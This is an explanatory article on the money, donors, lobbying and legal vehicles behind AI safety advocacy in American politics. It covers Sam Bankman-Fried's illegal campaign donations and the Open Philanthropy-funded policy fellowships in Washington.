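# AI safety groups in American politics and their conflict with the technology industry

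## The people, money and legal vehicles involved

AI safety groups in the United States are non-profit organisations, donors and political committees that try to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Since about 2020 they have funded research, placed policy staff in Washington, lobbied Congress and the states, and spent heavily on elections. The Trump White House and much of the technology industry oppose them. Opponents say the groups exaggerate the danger, serve the political left, and ask for rules that would shield the largest AI companies from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulated company shapes the rules to serve itself.

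Donors worried about AI helped fund OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that now build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic has since become the main funder of a political network that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### Movements and companies

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It grew in Oxford and Silicon Valley in the 2010s, and its early causes were global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare (Matsakis, 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*). Part of the movement then turned to humanity's long-term future, reasoning that a catastrophe that ended civilisation would take far more lives, counting those of people not yet born, than any present disease. They ranked superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, high among the possible causes of such a catastrophe.

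The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and donors who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The phrase "AI safety" once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to the AI factions, it now also covers research on making AI systems follow their programmers' intentions and preventing them from seeking power in ways that could harm people.

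Many people in AI safety have ties to effective altruism (EA), but the two groups are not the same. Plenty of effective altruists work on malaria or factory farming and take no part in AI policy. The AI safety community also includes computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who came to the subject through research on neural networks. The two groups overlap most in money and staff, which can make it hard to say whether a given organisation is an EA organisation.

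A critic who calls an organisation "EA-linked" may mean that it has a grant from an effective altruism (EA) funder, that its founder was once part of the movement, or that it shares the movement's opinions. These are not equally good evidence of control. The label is hard to apply to two groups that started work in Washington in 2023. Eric Gastfriend, co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had earlier co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, but told Matsakis that he was funding the new organisation himself. Daniel Colson of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had once co-directed a project to start EA student groups at every college. By 2023 he was distancing himself from the movement, and he said that the institute's first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Matsakis nonetheless placed the institute in the same broad ideological tradition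 as groups with EA funding.

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. Accelerationists want them to develop AI as fast as possible, with little regulation. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* describes accelerationists as one pole of opinion in Silicon Valley. It contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who believes that badly guided AI could wipe out humanity, with leading OpenAI investors who think such fears are misplaced.

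The accelerationists' main argument is also about lives. They say AI will speed up science and medicine, so delaying it harms people too, and people alive today owe it to future generations to hurry. This is similar in form to the effective altruists' reasoning about the future, but the two groups disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether regulation would reduce the risk. The best-known statement of the accelerationist position is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. As Prospect notes, its targets include "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", fields in which many people have never worried about superintelligence.

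Nor does everyone fit on a line between two poles. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing ideologies. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, points out that Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, the progressive senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. (Justen works at a journalism centre that one of the main safety donors funds, and says so.)

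### The donors

The largest source of money is the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Matsakis reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million by October 2023 on preventing harm from future AI models. That total includes a good deal of technical research, so it is not a lobbying budget.

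The money often reached Washington through intermediaries. Open Philanthropy gave $2.7 million to Rethink Priorities, a think tank with ties to effective altruism, to study AI governance. Rethink Priorities in turn funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began publishing in autumn 2023. Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and the Center for a New American Security, an established defence think tank whose work goes well beyond AI.

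Three other donors matter for the early period:

- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, has funded work on risks to human survival for more than a decade. Tallinn's own account of the year 2024 put the grants that these donations paid for at about $51 million, much of it for AI safety.
- Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made one very large gift. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a holding of another cryptocurrency with a market value of roughly $665 million. What the institute could realise depended on the price at which it sold.
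- The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. By September 2022 it had committed about $160 million to AI, pandemic preparedness and other causes. FTX collapsed two months later, and some of the promised grants never arrived.

These figures measure different things (a running total, one year's grants, a gift at market value, a set of commitments), so they can't be added together. They do give a rough scale, with private donors having put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety before either OpenAI or Anthropic reported $1 million of federal lobbying in a quarter.

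### How safety donors helped to create the labs

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to influence how a leading laboratory handled safety. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

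The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021, declaring safety its purpose. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of that came from FTX and its sister trading firm. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares from that investment in 2024 to repay creditors.

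Tallinn and Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic, so they had a financial stake in the company while funding groups that worked on its regulation. Open Philanthropy could expect no profit from its OpenAI grant, which was a gift to a non-profit. The shareholdings created a real conflict of interest, and the charge of regulatory capture starts from it. The conflict does not show that the donors wanted regulation in order to profit, and Tallinn had been funding work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed.

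Anthropic is building a technology that it considers dangerous, a position it calls "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by Lansing (2026) in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. Much of the safety community accepted that reasoning in 2021, but its members later disagreed about whether it still held.

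### Four legal routes to influence

American law allows several ways of spending money to gain political influence, which differ in what the spender may do and what the public can find out.

**Charity.** Donors to a charity, or 501(c)(3) organisation after the relevant paragraph of the tax code, can deduct their gifts from taxable income. This is the most valuable privilege of any of the legal vehicles, and it comes with the tightest limits. A charity may not support or oppose any candidate, and lobbying may take up only a small part of its work. Charities that opt for the tax authority's fixed scale can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, whatever the size of their budget. Research and most policy education don't count as lobbying, so a think tank can do a lot of policy work within these limits. A charity must publish an annual return with its income, its grants and the pay of its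 senior staff. It can usually withhold the names of its donors, although a private foundation cannot.

A **501(c)(4) organisation**, or "social welfare" group, may lobby without limit. It may also work for or against candidates, provided that this is not its primary activity. Its donors get no tax deduction. The group must report what it spends directly on election advertising, but in most cases it need not say who gave the money. Groups that do not disclose their donors put a record $1.9 billion into the 2024 elections (Massoglia, 2025, *Money in Politics Roundup*). Several AI safety groups run a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side, with separate accounts.

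**Registered lobbying.** Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company or non-profit whose staff regularly press federal officials on laws or rules must register once its spending passes a low threshold, and then report every quarter. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is a typical example. It lists seven lobbyists, a dozen numbered bills and the bodies they contacted: both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury. The form requires a good-faith estimate of spending to the nearest $10,000 and, when a lobbyist is first listed, their earlier government posts. Anthropic's team has worked for both parties. Benjamin Merkel was a Senate liaison in the Biden White House, and Jared Powell was chief of staff to the Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers.

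Filers do not have to state on the form whether they support a bill. For example, Anthropic's entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act reads "matters related to export controls and distillation" (training one model on another's output). This shows that the company lobbied on the bill, but not whether it wanted the bill to pass. The filings also do not break down spending by subject, so they do not show how much went to lobbying on safety rules and how much to lobbying on energy supply or government contracts.

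**Super PAC.** A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from companies, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It makes independent expenditures, typically on advertisements for or against a named candidate, and must report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), within a day or two if they are large. It must also name every donor who gives it more than $200 in a year.

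Anthropic set up an ordinary company PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. It can give directly to candidates, but its money comes from employees' voluntary contributions, which are legally capped at $5,000 per person per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). These limits make a company PAC useful mainly for gaining access to lawmakers.

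Both sides of the AI dispute combine these vehicles. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists direct lobbying, PACs and 501(c)(4) organisations among the company's methods. Leading the Future, a network funded mainly by OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, includes both super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups. It favours light regulation and a federal law that overrides state AI laws (preemption).

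### The path of a dollar

Anthropic is the chief funder of the rival network, Public First. On 12 February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4). Bloomberg Government reported the gift the same day in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First Action had no general duty to name Anthropic as a donor, and the public knows about the gift because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

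Public First Action pooled the money with whatever other donors had given, and its managers decided how to use it. They paid $3 million to a PAC that backed Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The article mistakenly calls Public First Action itself a super PAC. The difference matters here because a super PAC would have had to list its donors. A spokesperson had already confirmed to ABC News (2026) in the spring that a PAC associated with the group was supporting Bores.

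The PAC then bought advertising, which is subject to strict disclosure rules. It must tell the FEC how much it spent, which candidate the spending concerned and who its donors were. But a voter who looks up the PAC will find Public First Action's name, not Anthropic's. To connect an advertisement with Anthropic, the voter must also know about the February announcement.

Anthropic funded a group that funded advertising for Bores, but the records don't show that Anthropic's money bought any particular advertisement. Anthropic sent its second $20 million in late July, after the June primary, so that money cannot have paid for the Bores campaign. The February money could have, but it shared an account with other donors' money, which could have paid for the campaign instead.

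A 501(c)(4) can also buy advertising itself instead of giving to a super PAC. Public First Action spent about $100,000 on an advertisement praising Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic representative from Illinois. Individuals can give directly to a super PAC rather than through a 501(c)(4), and federal records then list the gift under the donor's name. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei had made such a gift to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

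### How much the companies spend on lobbying

Federal lobbying has the best public figures, and the labs' spending on it is still modest by Washington's standards. Anthropic reported spending $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 and $720,000 in the whole year, according to filings collected by LegiList, a website on Congress. Its spending in 2025 totaled $3.13 million. Anthropic (2026) reported another $1.56 million for January to March 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported $1.97 million for April to June, so the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

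OpenAI started well ahead, spending $1.8 million on lobbying in 2024 by Massoglia's count, but has since fallen behind. It spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, a company record at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent $1.2 million in the second quarter.

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is over eight times Anthropic's total, though Meta lobbies on social media, privacy and children's safety as well as AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta accounted for $7.1 million of the $20 million that 11 large technology companies reported, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One, published by Fortune (2026). For the third quarter it reported $5.9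 million, again the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier.

The safety non-profits are new to registered lobbying. The Center for AI Safety registered its first federal lobbyist only in 2023, when Colson's institute was still planning to begin formal lobbying. Before then, their influence came through research, polling and meetings, little of which would appear in lobbying totals.

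Adding companies' reported lobbying spending to the fees reported by outside lobbying firms counts some money twice, because a company's figure is meant to include those fees. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* corrects for this and puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.33 billion, of which Anthropic's share was about 0.06%. Anthropic uses the accounting method that follows the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions, so its total excludes advertising aimed at the public and lobbying in state capitals, including Sacramento and Albany, where much of the fight over AI rules has taken place.

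Some of the AI industry's money supports regulation. Anthropic, which asks for more regulation than its rivals do, outspent OpenAI on lobbying in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His point about the size of the sums is better supported, especially for elections. Anthropic's February gift to Public First Action alone was more than six times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. By the end of June, the two largest AI political groups had raised over $200 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $37 million on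 federal lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026.

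## Sam Bankman-Fried's political donations, 2020 to 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, was among the largest reported donors in the 2022 midterm elections. His fortune came from Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and from FTX, the exchange he founded in 2019. In 2020 he gave $5 million to a group that advertised for Joe Biden. Over the next two years he funded a lobbying group and a super PAC, and he and two colleagues made hundreds of contributions to politicians of both parties. Much of the money turned out to belong to FTX's customers.

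### Lobbying for pandemic prevention

Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe, a former trader and congressional aide, started Guarding Against Pandemics during the Covid-19 pandemic. The group wanted Congress to include $30 billion for pandemic prevention in the Democrats' 2021 budget bill, as a first payment towards a $65 billion Biden administration plan. It hired a lobbying firm and bought advertising in key states. InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, a profile on a conservative website, put the group's 2022 lobbying spending at more than $1 million.

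The $30 billion was under 1% of the proposed $3.5 trillion bill, and some experts told The American Prospect that it might pass more easily if it drew little attention. But no group of voters was demanding the money, which made it easy to cut. Negotiations between the House and Senate left far less than $30 billion, and Senator Joe Manchin then blocked the whole bill. According to Schleifer, a reporter at Puck, the Bankman-Fried brothers turned to a state ballot initiative in California, which their lobbying group backed with $12 million.

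AI played no visible part in this campaign. The group's 2021 fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Guarding Against Pandemics*, is about "global catastrophic biological risk" and does not mention AI. Effective altruists often class engineered pandemics and advanced AI together as threats to civilisation. By 2021, Covid had given members of Congress a reason to listen to arguments about pandemics, but no comparable event had done so for AI.

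Readers of the appeal asked whether the group was as non-partisan as it said. Its political action committee was collecting donations through ActBlue, a Democratic fundraising platform, and one commenter warned that the group could look like "another Democrat front group". The organisers answered that the candidates they had found so far were Democrats and that they would add Republicans later. Someone who worked with the group added that it made sense to lobby Democrats because they controlled Congress. That is a fair defence of the lobbying, but it doesn't explain why the Bankman-Frieds' super PAC also spent only on Democrats.

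### The super PAC

Protect Our Future began in January 2022 with the stated aim of electing "champions for pandemic prevention". By the end of June it had raised $28 million, of which $23 million came from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, according to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC*. By 21 July it had spent $21.3 million, all of it in Democratic primaries for the House of Representatives. Only two outside groups had spent more on that year's elections. In a safe seat the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, so a donor looking for allies can get more for their money in the primary than in the general election.

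A spokesman told The Hill, for *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID*, that the chosen candidates shared an interest in pandemic preparedness. Lucy McBath of Georgia, for example, had helped secure money for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Opponents suspected that the real interest was cryptocurrency, which Congress was then considering how to regulate. *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected press reports that support this suspicion. The PAC spent nearly $1 million helping Maxwell Frost, a Florida candidate, almost all of it after he announced a crypto advisory council for his campaign. The American Prospect reported that Bankman-Fried's money was often spent against progressives, such as Nida Allam in a North Carolina primary. Bankman-Fried may still have been sincerely interested in pandemics,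 since he could pursue both aims by backing the same candidate.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

About half of the PAC's spending went to one candidate, Carrick Flynn. He grew up in Oregon, trained as a lawyer at Yale and moved back to the state in 2020. In February 2022 he entered the Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th district, a new seat with no incumbent. He had never held office.

Flynn is also the closest link between Bankman-Fried's election spending and AI. He had co-founded GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and had written about superintelligence with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had also worked on pandemic preparedness at a philanthropy funded by a Facebook co-founder, and his campaign named pandemic prevention as its first priority. The advertisements gave voters little reason to think of him as an AI candidate.

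Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, found in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) that by late April no other congressional candidate had drawn even half as much outside spending as Flynn. Protect Our Future spent $10.5 million promoting him. In the last days before the vote, it also spent nearly $940,000 attacking his main rival, state representative Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022) reported the first $813,000. A researcher at OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, said the PAC's spending was several times the previous record for one group in a House primary, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don't always win elections*.

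Two other groups joined in:

- House Majority PAC, which normally helps Democrats to beat Republicans, spent about $1 million on Flynn. Six of his eight rivals issued a joint statement condemning it, as Salon (2022) reported. The PAC told HuffPost that backing Flynn was a step towards a Democratic majority. Bankman-Fried had given it $6 million shortly beforehand, which became public only after the primary, in Willamette Week's *Nancy Pelosi's House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire* (2022). The timing suggests a bargain but does not prove one.
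- Justice Unites Us, a new super PAC for Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Its money came from Protect Our Future. Under federal reporting deadlines it had to disclose the spending in April but could wait until after the vote to name the donor, as Willamette Week explained in *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022).

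Groups that Bankman-Fried funded spent a total of roughly $13 million on the race. Salinas, who had about $1 million in super PAC support of her own, won in May with about twice as many votes as Flynn. Flynn came second of nine candidates and endorsed her.

### What effective altruists concluded

Daniel Eth, an effective altruist who had donated the legal maximum to Flynn, published *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* as the votes came in. Eth thought the defeat was avoidable. Flynn had few local allies, had voted in only 2 of the previous 30 elections, and made mistakes that an experienced politician would have avoided. Opponents attacked the crypto money but not effective altruism, although Flynn was a vegan who had written about superintelligent AI. Eth guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of reaching Congress if they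 put in years of local work.

There is little evidence for that estimate. Eth pointed out that other candidates with Bankman-Fried's support and more political experience were winning, but many of them were established politicians who might have won without him. Eth was more persuasive about the movement's reasoning during the campaign. Some supporters had urged others to donate because a betting market gave Flynn and Salinas each about a 50% chance of winning, which they took to mean that the vote would be close. The odds could equally have meant that nobody knew who would win, and Eth thought effective altruists would have noticed this in any other context.

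A Democratic organiser from the district replied in the comments that the forum had missed how the campaign looked to people in the district. Three of the advertisements sometimes ran during one hour-long television programme, yet voters still asked the organiser what Flynn had done. Federal records showed fewer than ten contributions from Oregonians outside Flynn's family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. The organiser also objected to the attacks on Salinas, one of which had treated a $250 gift from a drug company in 2018 as if the company were financing her campaign.

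In July another forum post, *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power*, argued against running candidates at all, because the results would likely be somewhere between neutral and harmful. It suggested that effective altruists would do better by influencing officials already in office.

### How the money split by party

Bankman-Fried's reported political contributions made him look like a Democratic donor. They totaled $39.9 million for 2021 and 2022, according to Roll Call. At least $29 million of this went to Protect Our Future and House Majority PAC.

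His Republican money was harder to see. The Intercept (2022) reported that Ryan Salame, who ran FTX's Bahamian subsidiary, gave $12 million to American Dream Federal Action, a PAC devoted to electing Republicans. Salame's gifts, mostly to Republicans, reached $23 million, according to BizPac Review's *Here's What the Corporate Media and Biden DOJ Aren't Telling You* (2024). The same article, from a conservative site, describes a $10 million gift from Bankman-Fried to One Nation, a group tied to the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell. One Nation is a 501(c)(4), so it did not have to disclose him as a donor. Puck first reported the gift, and prosecutors later confirmed it.

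After FTX failed, Bankman-Fried claimed to have given as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but through undisclosed channels, Fortune (2023) reported. The claim looks exaggerated. Salame's gifts and the One Nation payment come to about $33 million, which is less than Bankman-Fried reported giving in his own name, even before counting Singh's gifts to Democrats. Still, counting only the gifts in Bankman-Fried's own name would miss a very large Republican share.

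The *Superseding Indictment* (2023) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes how the arrangement worked. Bankman-Fried did not want to be known as a left-wing partisan or to have his name linked to Republican candidates. Alameda therefore sent money to the personal bank accounts of Singh and Salame, and the money quickly went from there to campaigns as if it were their own. Alameda's books recorded the transfers as "loans" or "expenses", mostly without loan agreements or interest. Singh handled the Democratic side. A consultant told him he would be the "center left face of our spending", and he gave to at least one group he was uncomfortable supporting. The participants arranged payments in an auto-deleting chat called "Donation Processing". In one exchange, Bankman-Fried had a $107,000 gift to New York's Democratic Party moved from his own name to Singh's.

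The scheme broke federal laws against giving in another person's name and against companies giving to candidates. In dozens of cases, using other people's names also let Bankman-Fried exceed the limit on what one person may give to a candidate. Prosecutors counted more than 300 illegal contributions worth tens of millions of dollars. They put the total for the whole political operation at over $100 million, close to the $93 million that FTX's bankruptcy lawyers had found.

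Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas told the United States that it had not extradited him on that count, according to *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). The judge let prosecutors present the donations as evidence for the other charges. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, and he received 25 years in prison. Singh and Salame pleaded guilty to conspiring to break campaign finance law, and Salame received seven and a half years.

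Salame told a confidant in a message that the aim of the donations was to replace anti-crypto politicians in both parties with pro-crypto ones. Prosecutors quoted the message in their 2024 sentencing memorandum for Salame, and wrote that the donations also served other causes Bankman-Fried favoured. On this evidence, winning friendly regulation for FTX was a main purpose of the wider giving, whatever Bankman-Fried hoped to achieve on pandemics.

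### After FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterm elections. The staff of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would not be able to honour many of its grants. Some recipients gave money back. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in 2023 to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022.

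The estate also sued individuals, including Nick Beckstead, who had run the Future Fund. *Jason's Shortform*, a forum commentary on the case, pointed out that the complaint did not allege that Beckstead knew of the fraud. Politicians returned much less. CoinDesk (2024) reported that 251 candidates had returned a little over $3 million by March 2024.

Opponents of AI regulation still cite the episode. In March 2026 Think Big, a PAC in the Leading the Future network, sent campaign material linking Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, to Bankman-Fried's 2022 donations (Grigera Naón, 2026). The White House likewise treated safety groups and their donors as a single operation when it later alleged a "Doomer Industrial Complex."

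This is a weak argument about honesty. Prosecutors accept that even Salame, a senior executive who lent his name to the illegal donations, did not know at the time that Bankman-Fried was stealing from customers. A charity that received a grant was far less able to find out. The money also went beyond one movement. According to a CoinDesk headline (2026), one in three members of Congress had received cash from FTX's bosses.

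The episode counts against the movement's judgement. Its organisations relied on one newly made fortune for a large share of their plans, and Bankman-Fried's political groups used gaps in the law to hide from voters who was paying. Customers' money also funded Guarding Against Pandemics, according to the prosecutors' memorandum reprinted in HackerNoon's *Charity or Fraud*. The prosecutors attributed the theft partly to his belief that he could put other people's money to better use. That belief is a hazard for a philosophy that judges actions by how much good they do, though one man's crimes cannot show how often its followers act on it.

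The link to AI policy is even weaker. Bankman-Fried's lobbyists asked for pandemic funding, his colleague described a plan to elect politicians friendly to crypto, and the one AI researcher he tried to get elected to Congress lost.

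## Donor-funded fellows and advisers in Washington, 2022 to 2025

From 2022 Open Philanthropy paid for specialists in AI and biotechnology to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This was a cheaper way to bring people with an interest in AI risk into government than Bankman-Fried's failed attempt to put Carrick Flynn into Congress. Open Philanthropy spent $2.9 million on the first 15 specialists. A separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over the programme, and by early 2026 more than 80 fellows had found places.

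### How the fellowship worked

Open Philanthropy advertised the first round in 2021 in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*. It said it aimed to enlarge the community of people working where US policy meets its "longtermism-motivated work", meaning its work to protect humanity's long-term future. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the project. He had been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months and had then worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy.

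Applicants sent in a CV and short essays, and Open Philanthropy chose among them with the help of outside advisers. Fellows chosen for agencies and think tanks trained part-time for eight to ten weeks, learning how federal institutions work and how to write for policymakers. Those chosen for Congress trained full-time for three weeks with a partner organisation.

Each finalist then had to find a host office. The programme arranged introductions and coached finalists for interviews, but the offices decided whom to take. Anyone without a place at the end of the matching period had to leave the programme. All 15 finalists in the first year found a place, according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the programme page for the second round.

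Fellows worked full-time for their hosts for six or twelve months, and could renew for up to two years in most tracks. In the second round the standard stipend was $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for recent graduates at think tanks, plus $15,000 towards health care. Open Philanthropy paid some of the first fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host required.

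*Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, names the fellows in the first round and gives its cost as $2,869,940. Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks and research groups. Three went to federal agencies, including the Pentagon's policy office, and two to the Senate. The money paid for a cohort that Open Philanthropy ran before Horizon became independent, though press reports often call the sum Horizon's seed funding. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon separate launch grants.

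The host and the fellow agreed on the work. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot mentioned projects on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. Another fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests. Zwetsloot founded the fellowship programme and had reason to choose uncontroversial examples, but they show that not all the fellows were working on extinction risk.

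### What Politico reported

Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, brought the programme to wide attention in October 2023. Congress was then considering its first major AI laws, and Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading the effort. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, and that the network behind them was steering Washington's attention towards AI's long-term risks.

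*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised evidence that Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, a senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who was promoting a licensing scheme for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

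The placements are not in doubt, and Good Ventures itself lists the first fellow in Heinrich's office. Lazzaro goes too far in calling the influence covert, since Open Philanthropy had advertised the programme for two years. A fellow's presence in an office also does not show what the fellow changed there. Bordelon did establish that one donor had unusual access to the senators writing AI policy, which is reason enough to ask what safeguards applied.

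According to Lazzaro, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay for such staff. People who join an agency under the act must obey the criminal law on conflicts of interest, which bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. Under the Senate's own rules, a fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct, and the fellow's supervisor must report the arrangement to the ethics committee. House guidance forbids offices to give a privately paid fellow duties that benefit the sponsoring organisation, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge.

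These rules deal with the fellow and the sponsor, in this case Horizon, but they do not clearly cover a donor to the sponsor who has opinions about the policy or owns shares in a company it affects.

### RAND and the executive order

Bordelon's next major report on the network, in December 2023, was about the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and served in the Biden White House. In October 2023 he was one of five trustees of a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, and at one point he advised Horizon.

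President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, giving federal agencies more than 100 tasks. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about the models' training and safety test results. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order contained all six policy recommendations a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress that September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). This overlap fits Politico's account, although agencies and outside experts were discussing similar ideas at the time.

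Days before Biden signed the executive order, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed it. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quoted RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, describing the think tank's role as doing research and sharing it. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true if his staff did the drafting.

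Think tanks often send officials suggested text. Politico, in a passage that Liberty Nation reprinted, cited an AI researcher who distinguished helping officials carry out their own priorities from being the first to recommend key provisions, which the researcher called an "influence operation". That seems harsh for advice the White House was free to reject, but RAND had more say over Section 4 than an ordinary commenter.

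The money is weaker evidence. Cruz put Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND in 2023 at $16 million. Most of that was a $10.5 million gift for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) dates this gift to October, the month of the signing, so it probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting. The rest could have paid for drafting, but the sums do not show that Open Philanthropy asked for any provision.

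### The same questions in Britain

Reporters in Britain asked similar questions about Rishi Sunak's government, which held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) looked at Paul Christiano, a member of the government's AI taskforce and an effective altruist who had worked at OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Christiano was a technical adviser to it and lived with Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center, one of the government's technical partners for the summit. The department responsible did not answer when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

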